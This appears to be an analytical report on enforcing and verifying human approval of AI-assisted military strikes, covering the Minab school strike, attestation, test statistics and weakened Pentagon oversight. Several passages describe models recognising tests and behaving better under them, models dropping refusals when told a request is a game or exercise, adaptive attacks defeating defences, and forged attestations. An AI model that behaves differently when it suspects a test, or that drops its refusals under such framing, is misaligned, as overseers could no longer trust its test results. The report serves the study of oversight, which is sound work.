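Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second, and then had to recall the symbol on one of them. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

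When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

Military training may explain some of the difference between the studies, and so may the evidence available to participants. Cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer who sees a recommendation and a map pin is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's advice. Deliberation alone may not be enough, because their participants had already committed to an answer and most still changed it.

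Even experts who can see the evidence themselves can defer too much to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Operators might place even more trust in a targeting system that had been right for weeks.

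### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, southeastern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported at least 123 dead children, while Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults had died.

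The Pentagon has not published its investigation. AP (2026) found in July that there was no final accounting after more than 120 days, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that there was still none in late November. An official told Egypt Independent that investigators had submitted findings in April, but that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

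Most accounts agree that the military had outdated information. A preliminary inquiry found that Central Command had used coordinates based on old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unnoticed and military systems didn't exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

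AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on Maven among the causes, alongside faulty intelligence and old images (summarised in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. These accounts are partly compatible, because software may recommend a site that an old database lists as a naval base, and people may then trust the recommendation too much.

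Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). His uncertainty fits the court's finding that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive part in choosing the target.

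David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, a signed-approval gate would probably have allowed the missile launch, because an authorised officer would have signed a record that matched the weapon's coordinates. A second signature might not have helped. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, and two officers relying on the same information would probably make the same mistake.

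If the record had included the date of the newest image and any unresolved analysts' notes, the gate could have blocked the strike until someone dealt with them. But the gate could check for such notes only if the database that held them was connected to the planning software.

### What a refusal adds as a second layer

A model's refusals can still catch some of what gets past a gate. The chance that both layers fail on an unapproved order is

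P(both fail) = P(gate fails) × P(model misses it, given that the gate failed)

Suppose the gate fails once in 1,000 cases and the model misses one violation in 10. If the failures are independent, both layers fail once in 10,000 cases. If the model misses half of the cases that the gate misses, both fail once in 2,000. An engineer could reach that same rate without any refusals by halving the gate's failure rate.

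How much the model helps therefore depends on why the gate failed. If a programming error disables the expiry check, a model that compares dates may detect that the approval is a week old. If someone steals an officer's key, the gate receives a valid signature and the model receives a convincing statement of approval, so both will probably fail. An owner who switches off the gate can also rewrite the system prompt.

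A second layer can also make people careless with the first. If officers leave their keys unattended because they expect the model to catch misuse, the gate's failure rate might double from one in 1,000 to one in 500. A model that misses half of those cases would then bring the combined rate back to one in 1,000, which is no better than the original gate alone. Models can make the same mistake, as Claude did when it relied on the access controls to deal with the forbidden passwords.

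The model may be more useful for checking the details of a strike, which the gate can't judge. Before the officer signs, the model could point out that the newest image is years old or that a school appears at the same address. The Minab school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times, so a model with access to that information might have found the school. The model can give such a warning without knowing whether anyone has approved the strike. But it needs training or instructions to look for these problems, since commercial models usually complied when Vals AI asked them to mark targets in images of Minab.

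## What would have to be verified, and how

An armed force that has trained a model to refuse unapproved orders, or built an approval gate, may announce that its planning system enforces human approval. The announcement combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model that testers examined is the one now running | A hash of the weights, and a signed report from the machine that loaded them |
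| Nobody has changed the prompt, filters or agent software since the tests | A hash of each, and a signed log of every change |
| The model keeps the approval rule in realistic and hostile conditions | Many tests, some of them by people trying to defeat the rule |
| Every strike had a valid approval | Signed approvals matched against the weapons' own records |
| The approving officers had enough time and information | Staffing and timing records, and trials with deliberately wrong recommendations |

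Approval records are probably the easiest of these to audit. If a unit fired 1,000 missiles and has signed approvals for 990, ten launches need an explanation. The missile count comes from supply staff, not from the planning software, so the comparison would also reveal strikes that bypassed the gate. It gets harder when one signature covers several missiles or a whole area.

### Checking that the tested model is the one running

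A hash can verify a model's weights as well as strike records. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, and a computer that reads two gigabytes a second can hash it in about eight minutes. If the result matches the hash of the tested file, the two files can be treated as identical.

But an operator could hash one file and run another. Attestation deals with this by getting evidence from the machine itself:

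1. As the machine starts, its processor hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the weights before loading them.
2. The checker sends the machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key tied to the chip.
4. The checker verifies the signature through the manufacturer and compares the hashes with those of the tested version.
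5. If everything matches, the checker can release the key that decrypts the weights, so the model runs only on a machine in the approved state.

Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a running program's memory so that the server's operator can't easily read or alter it. Intel and AMD build this into server processors, and Nvidia has offered it in AI chips since the H100. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing on the H100 slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, with a smaller slowdown for large models. Apple has used attestation since 2024 in a cloud service for its own AI models. It publishes the server software for inspection, and users' devices send data only to servers that prove they run a published version.

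The largest models run on many chips at once, so the connections between chips need protection too. Nvidia added this in its next generation. The technology is therefore usable for large models but still new. It is unclear whether any of the Pentagon's classified models run this way.

Attestation proves which software a machine loaded, but not that the software behaves as it should, so a model that never refuses an unapproved order can still pass. The system prompt arrives with each request, so the server would have to hash and log it separately. Agent software on another machine needs its own attestation. An operator could also keep a second, unattested server for requests the attested model would refuse. An approval gate could block orders from that server by accepting only those that carry a recent attestation from the machine that drafted them.

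Physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestations with them. Chipmakers generally don't intend the technology to stop physical attacks, which is reasonable when a customer rents servers from a large cloud company. It is less reassuring when the military runs the servers and is also the party being checked. Attestation would still catch honest mistakes, such as an old version left running after an update.

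### How many tests would be enough

Suppose testers send the model n unapproved requests, drawn independently from the kind it will meet in use, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
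|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The veterans' set of 221 military questions, described earlier, is too small to show that the failure rate is below about 1.4%, even if every question had tested approval and every answer had been right.

Three million tests would be much harder to write than to run. At ten seconds per test, a thousand copies of the model would finish in a little over eight hours. If an experienced officer needs 20 minutes to write a realistic scenario, 3,000 scenarios would take half a working year, and three million would take about 500 working years.

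Testers would therefore write fewer scenarios and have software reword them, so the results would no longer be independent. Suppose they write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times. If all the versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%.

Tests can establish much lower failure rates for a system that combines independent parts, like the two stronglinks in a nuclear warhead. A few thousand tests of each part can show that it fails at most about once in 1,000 cases, so the chance of both failing is at most about one in a million if they fail independently. Someone still has to show from the design that they do. Engineers can do this for an approval gate, which is a short program they can read, but it would be much harder for two language models trained on similar data.

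The 3/n calculation also applies to people. Airport screening machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. A headquarters could run a similar test in exercises by recommending wrong targets, such as a depot that became a clinic two years ago. If its officers caught all 30 such errors, their miss rate would probably be below 10%. Their miss rate could be higher in a war, because they may be more alert in an exercise than after several days of fighting.

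### Why a clean record can mislead

The bound applies only to requests like those in the tests. Suppose one wording in ten million gets the model to draft an unapproved order. Three million random tests would have a 74% chance of missing that wording, and it would hardly matter in ordinary use. But someone who searched for it and found it could get the model to draft such an order every time.

In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against manipulation of language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In a headquarters, the attacker may be an enemy, but could also be a staff officer who keeps rewording a request until the model complies and then shares the wording with colleagues. Testers can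 hire people to search for successful attacks in the same way. This shows how much effort an attack takes, but that effort can't be converted into a failure rate.

The bound also applies to only one set of weights, since fine-tuning or a new version can make a model less careful, as described earlier. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, so testers would have to repeat all the testing often and quickly. They would also need new scenarios whenever a developer might have trained a model on the old ones.

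A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose it recognises a share d of the tests and always keeps the rule in those. Only the others are informative, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − d))

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests as tests, passing all 3,000 supports a claim that it fails at most 1% of the time in real use, instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the results are not evidence of how it behaves in real use.

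Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on agent tasks than on chats, which is a problem for anyone testing a planning agent, because the agent may recognize the test.

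There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that new training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The training also made o3's reasoning refer more often to the possibility of a test, and the researchers found that such reasoning itself reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included comments about being tested in about 13% of the company's automated audits. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to suspecting a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more.

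The problem continued in 2026. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have meant little. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier.

A model could also mistake a real situation for a simulation, and may then apply an approval rule less carefully. In Vals AI's tests, the models mostly stopped refusing when told that they were playing a game. Armed forces often run exercises on the same software they use in war, and exercise messages normally carry the word "exercise", which anyone could type into a real request.

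Testers can make tests harder to detect by replaying real requests with the approval removed. These requests are classified, so the people best placed to write convincing tests are inside the organisation being tested.

### Whether a language model can meet safety-critical standards

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and weapons usually decide how much risk is tolerable, turn that into a maximum failure rate, and then gather evidence that the design meets it. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the phrase "minimal refusal rates", comes from this tradition. In a 2025 paper, she and Sarah Myers West argued that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer notions of "safety", and have used fears of an arms race to justify weaker thresholds for military use. She thinks language models should have to meet the same standards as any other part of a defence system.

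The Department of Defense directive already applies one of those standards, Military Standard 882E, to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The standard classes a mishap as "improbable" when its chance over an item's lifetime is below one in a million. For software, it relies less on failure rates than on how thoroughly engineers have examined the program. Where software has the most control over the most serious hazards, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code as well as test it. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, because the part that produces a refusal is spread across billions of numbers. Researchers have made a start by finding an internal direction that largely controls refusals, but this is far less than the analysis the standard requires.

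The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that many AI components are hard to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools for doing so are "still emerging".

Many engineers would reply to Khlaaf that the standard applies to the whole system, which can be safe even if one part is unreliable. In run-time assurance, an established practice in aviation, a simple, thoroughly checked program monitors a complex one and takes over when the complex one leaves safe limits. An approval gate could play that role for a planning model. This reply seems right about the system, but Khlaaf's point about refusals still stands, because the assurance would come from the gate and would hold even if the model failed often.

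Pentagon leaders disagree with her more directly. In their January strategy, they held that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. The White House memorandum of June 2026 likewise says that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy". There is a reasonable argument for moving faster. If officers working by hand lose track of an approval in 1% of cases, and a planning model does so in 0.1%, waiting for a model that does so in one case in a million keeps the worse process in use. But somebody would have to measure the first two rates, and there seems to be no public figure for either.

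### The directive's testing rules and the June order

The Department of Defense directive requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "against adaptive adversaries", including analysis of unexpected behaviour. This requirement applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon and whether or not its independent test office oversees the program. An urgent waiver of the senior reviews doesn't lift the testing rules, but it removes the step in which senior officials confirm the testing was adequate.

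The directive also requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to make sure the change hasn't degraded "critical safety features". Each new or revised operating state, such as a new search mode, needs its own tests, and changing how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. The test office directs this work.

These rules suit software with a list of modes better than a language model, which has no such list. New weights could alter the model's response to any request without adding a mode. Retesting would then depend on whether officials counted the approval rule as a critical safety feature, so naming it as one would help protect it. The directive also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. This ability helps them fix faults, but each retraining makes earlier test results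 less informative.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. Its testing rules don't cover planning software, which isn't a weapon system. OpenAI's contract may go slightly further, because its sentence on testing refers to "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" without the word "weapon". But that sentence cites the directive, so a court might apply the same limit. The sentence also requires testing only "before deployment".

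The June memorandum could have filled some of these gaps. The White House gave the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for TEVV, the government's term for checking that a system works as intended. The methods were to include "conformity verification", which might cover the kind of identity check that attestation provides. No methods appear to have been published by early December, and it is unclear whether the agencies submitted any. Two White House officials review the methods first, and the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

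The memorandum also calls for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but it sets no numerical threshold and doesn't mention the Pentagon's independent test office. The Council on Foreign Relations comments that a standard's value is limited by how well it can be verified.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the ordered update of the directive compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). A separate provision, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, covers notice of waivers. Lawmakers would learn from such notice that a weapon had skipped senior review, but not how well it had performed in tests.

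### The test office's capacity

The independent test office is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat, and it reports to both the secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered large cuts to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

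| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

Other counts of the cuts are higher. Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the starting figure at 126 posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100. By GAO's numbers, the testing office had about three programs per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four afterwards, even though it had dropped a third of its programs.

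Staff told GAO that they now oversee more programs, some in fields they don't know well, and that this raises the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. Overseeing a classified language model would require specialists, data and secure rooms, and the cuts affected all three.

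In his order, Hegseth predicted savings of more than $300 million a year, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The office has also regained 15 of the posts it lost, including four in its cyber assessment program. Software tends to arrive fastest through fast-track routes for buying new equipment. But the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on one such route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff worry that the services could use these routes to avoid testing.

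The public can now see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) also reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Senator Warren's office points out that the law requires an unclassified version.

A different part of the Pentagon, under the chief digital and AI officer, handles day-to-day oversight of military AI. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in that office, though the military services do much of the work themselves.

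GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that since August 2025 the chief AI officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. That under secretary, Emil Michael, led the negotiations with Anthropic and has pressed for faster adoption. The January strategy also redefined responsible AI to mean using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. An office in this position can still test models well, but it would have little reason to insist on an approval rule that slows its superiors.

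### Who could check, and what secrecy prevents

| Checker | What it could examine | What secrecy prevents | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared company staff | Weights, classifiers and, if the contract allows, logs | Telling the public or most of their colleagues what they find | The customer pays their employer |
| Independent test office | Weapons and their tests, including classified ones | Publishing classified results | Few staff, and planning software may not be on its list |
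| Inspector general | Orders, approval records and interviews | Publishing much of the evidence, and sometimes investigating at all | Usually arrives after the event |
| Congress | Budgets, testimony and classified briefings | Discussing findings openly or with most outside experts | Depends on the department's answers |
| Outside evaluators | Commercial versions of the models | Testing the mission model on real requests | Can't confirm that the two versions behave alike |

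Company staff understand the model best, so they could detect a failing classifier or a weakened refusal long before anyone else. But a critical report could cost their employer a large contract. Secrecy makes this conflict of interest worse because outsiders can't judge whether the staff looked hard enough.

The Pentagon's inspector general can compare approvals with strikes and question the officers involved, which no AI company can do. But US law allows the secretary of defense to block an investigation that involves matters such as operational plans, if he considers this necessary for national security. He must then explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, so a successor may hesitate to pursue an investigation that the secretary dislikes.

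Congress can order tests, withhold money and hear classified evidence, but it often waits for answers. Senator Warren's office notes that by May 2026 the Pentagon had not justified its staff cuts at the test office, and that by August it had acted on none of the 13 recommendations from an earlier GAO audit of weapons testing. A letter to Hegseth contained 26 further questions. Lawmakers would probably find it even harder to learn how often a classified model drafts unapproved orders.

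The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has unusually good access for an outside evaluator. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body separate from the Pentagon. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes agreements that give the center access to models before and after release and waive the usual terms of service so that it can try to break the safeguards. Evaluators with security clearances from such a body could test a mission model without working for its user or its developer. They would also need the real system prompt and agent software, since refusals depend on both.

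Private researchers can study only commercial models and leaked or released documents. The Intercept sued for OpenAI's contract and still couldn't establish which version was final, let alone how the resulting model behaves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI entirely on "institutional faith". Some secrecy about military AI is justified, because a published list of wordings that defeat a model would help an enemy. But a test office could publish the number of tests, the number of failures and the date of the last retest without revealing any of those wordings.

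### What OpenAI could verify about its own limits

Asked whether its agreement could let the Pentagon power autonomous weapons with its models, OpenAI answers, "we are confident that this cannot happen." The company relies partly on checks in its own cloud, which would give it an uneven view of the claims behind an approval rule:

| Claim | What OpenAI could establish from its own cloud |
|---|---|
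| The tested weights are running | Almost everything, because it runs the model |
| The prompt, filters and agent software are unchanged | The filters and any prompt it receives, but not agent software on military machines |
| The model keeps the approval rule | How it responds to the requests it receives, if staff may read them |
| Every strike had a valid approval | Whether the text mentions an approval |
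| The officers had time and information | Almost nothing |

The model developer's classifiers could flag violations that are visible in the text, such as a prompt that describes a weapon firing without review. They would miss a strike that an officer plans with another company's model, a radio message to a missile crew, and a short program that passes a ranking to a drone.

A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that no violations occurred. If the classifier catches a share s of violations, and reviewers confirm none among its flags over some period, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of violations is about 3/s. If s is 99%, the bound is about three. But when the output of an ordinary ranking request goes straight to a weapon, nothing in the text reveals the violation, so s is only the rate at which the classifier flags ordinary ranking requests. If that rate is 1%, the bound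 is about 300.

OpenAI's cleared engineers may learn more than its classifiers detect. An engineer who helps connect the model to other software could notice that a ranking goes straight to a drone, but only on projects the Pentagon invites OpenAI's staff to join.

OpenAI could verify much more if the Pentagon sent a signed approval with every request to draft a strike order. The company could check the signature itself and keep its own record. But that record would show who approved which strike and when, which the Pentagon would have good security reasons to keep from a contractor. To enforce approval, OpenAI would also have to block unsigned requests, which could conflict with the June memorandum.
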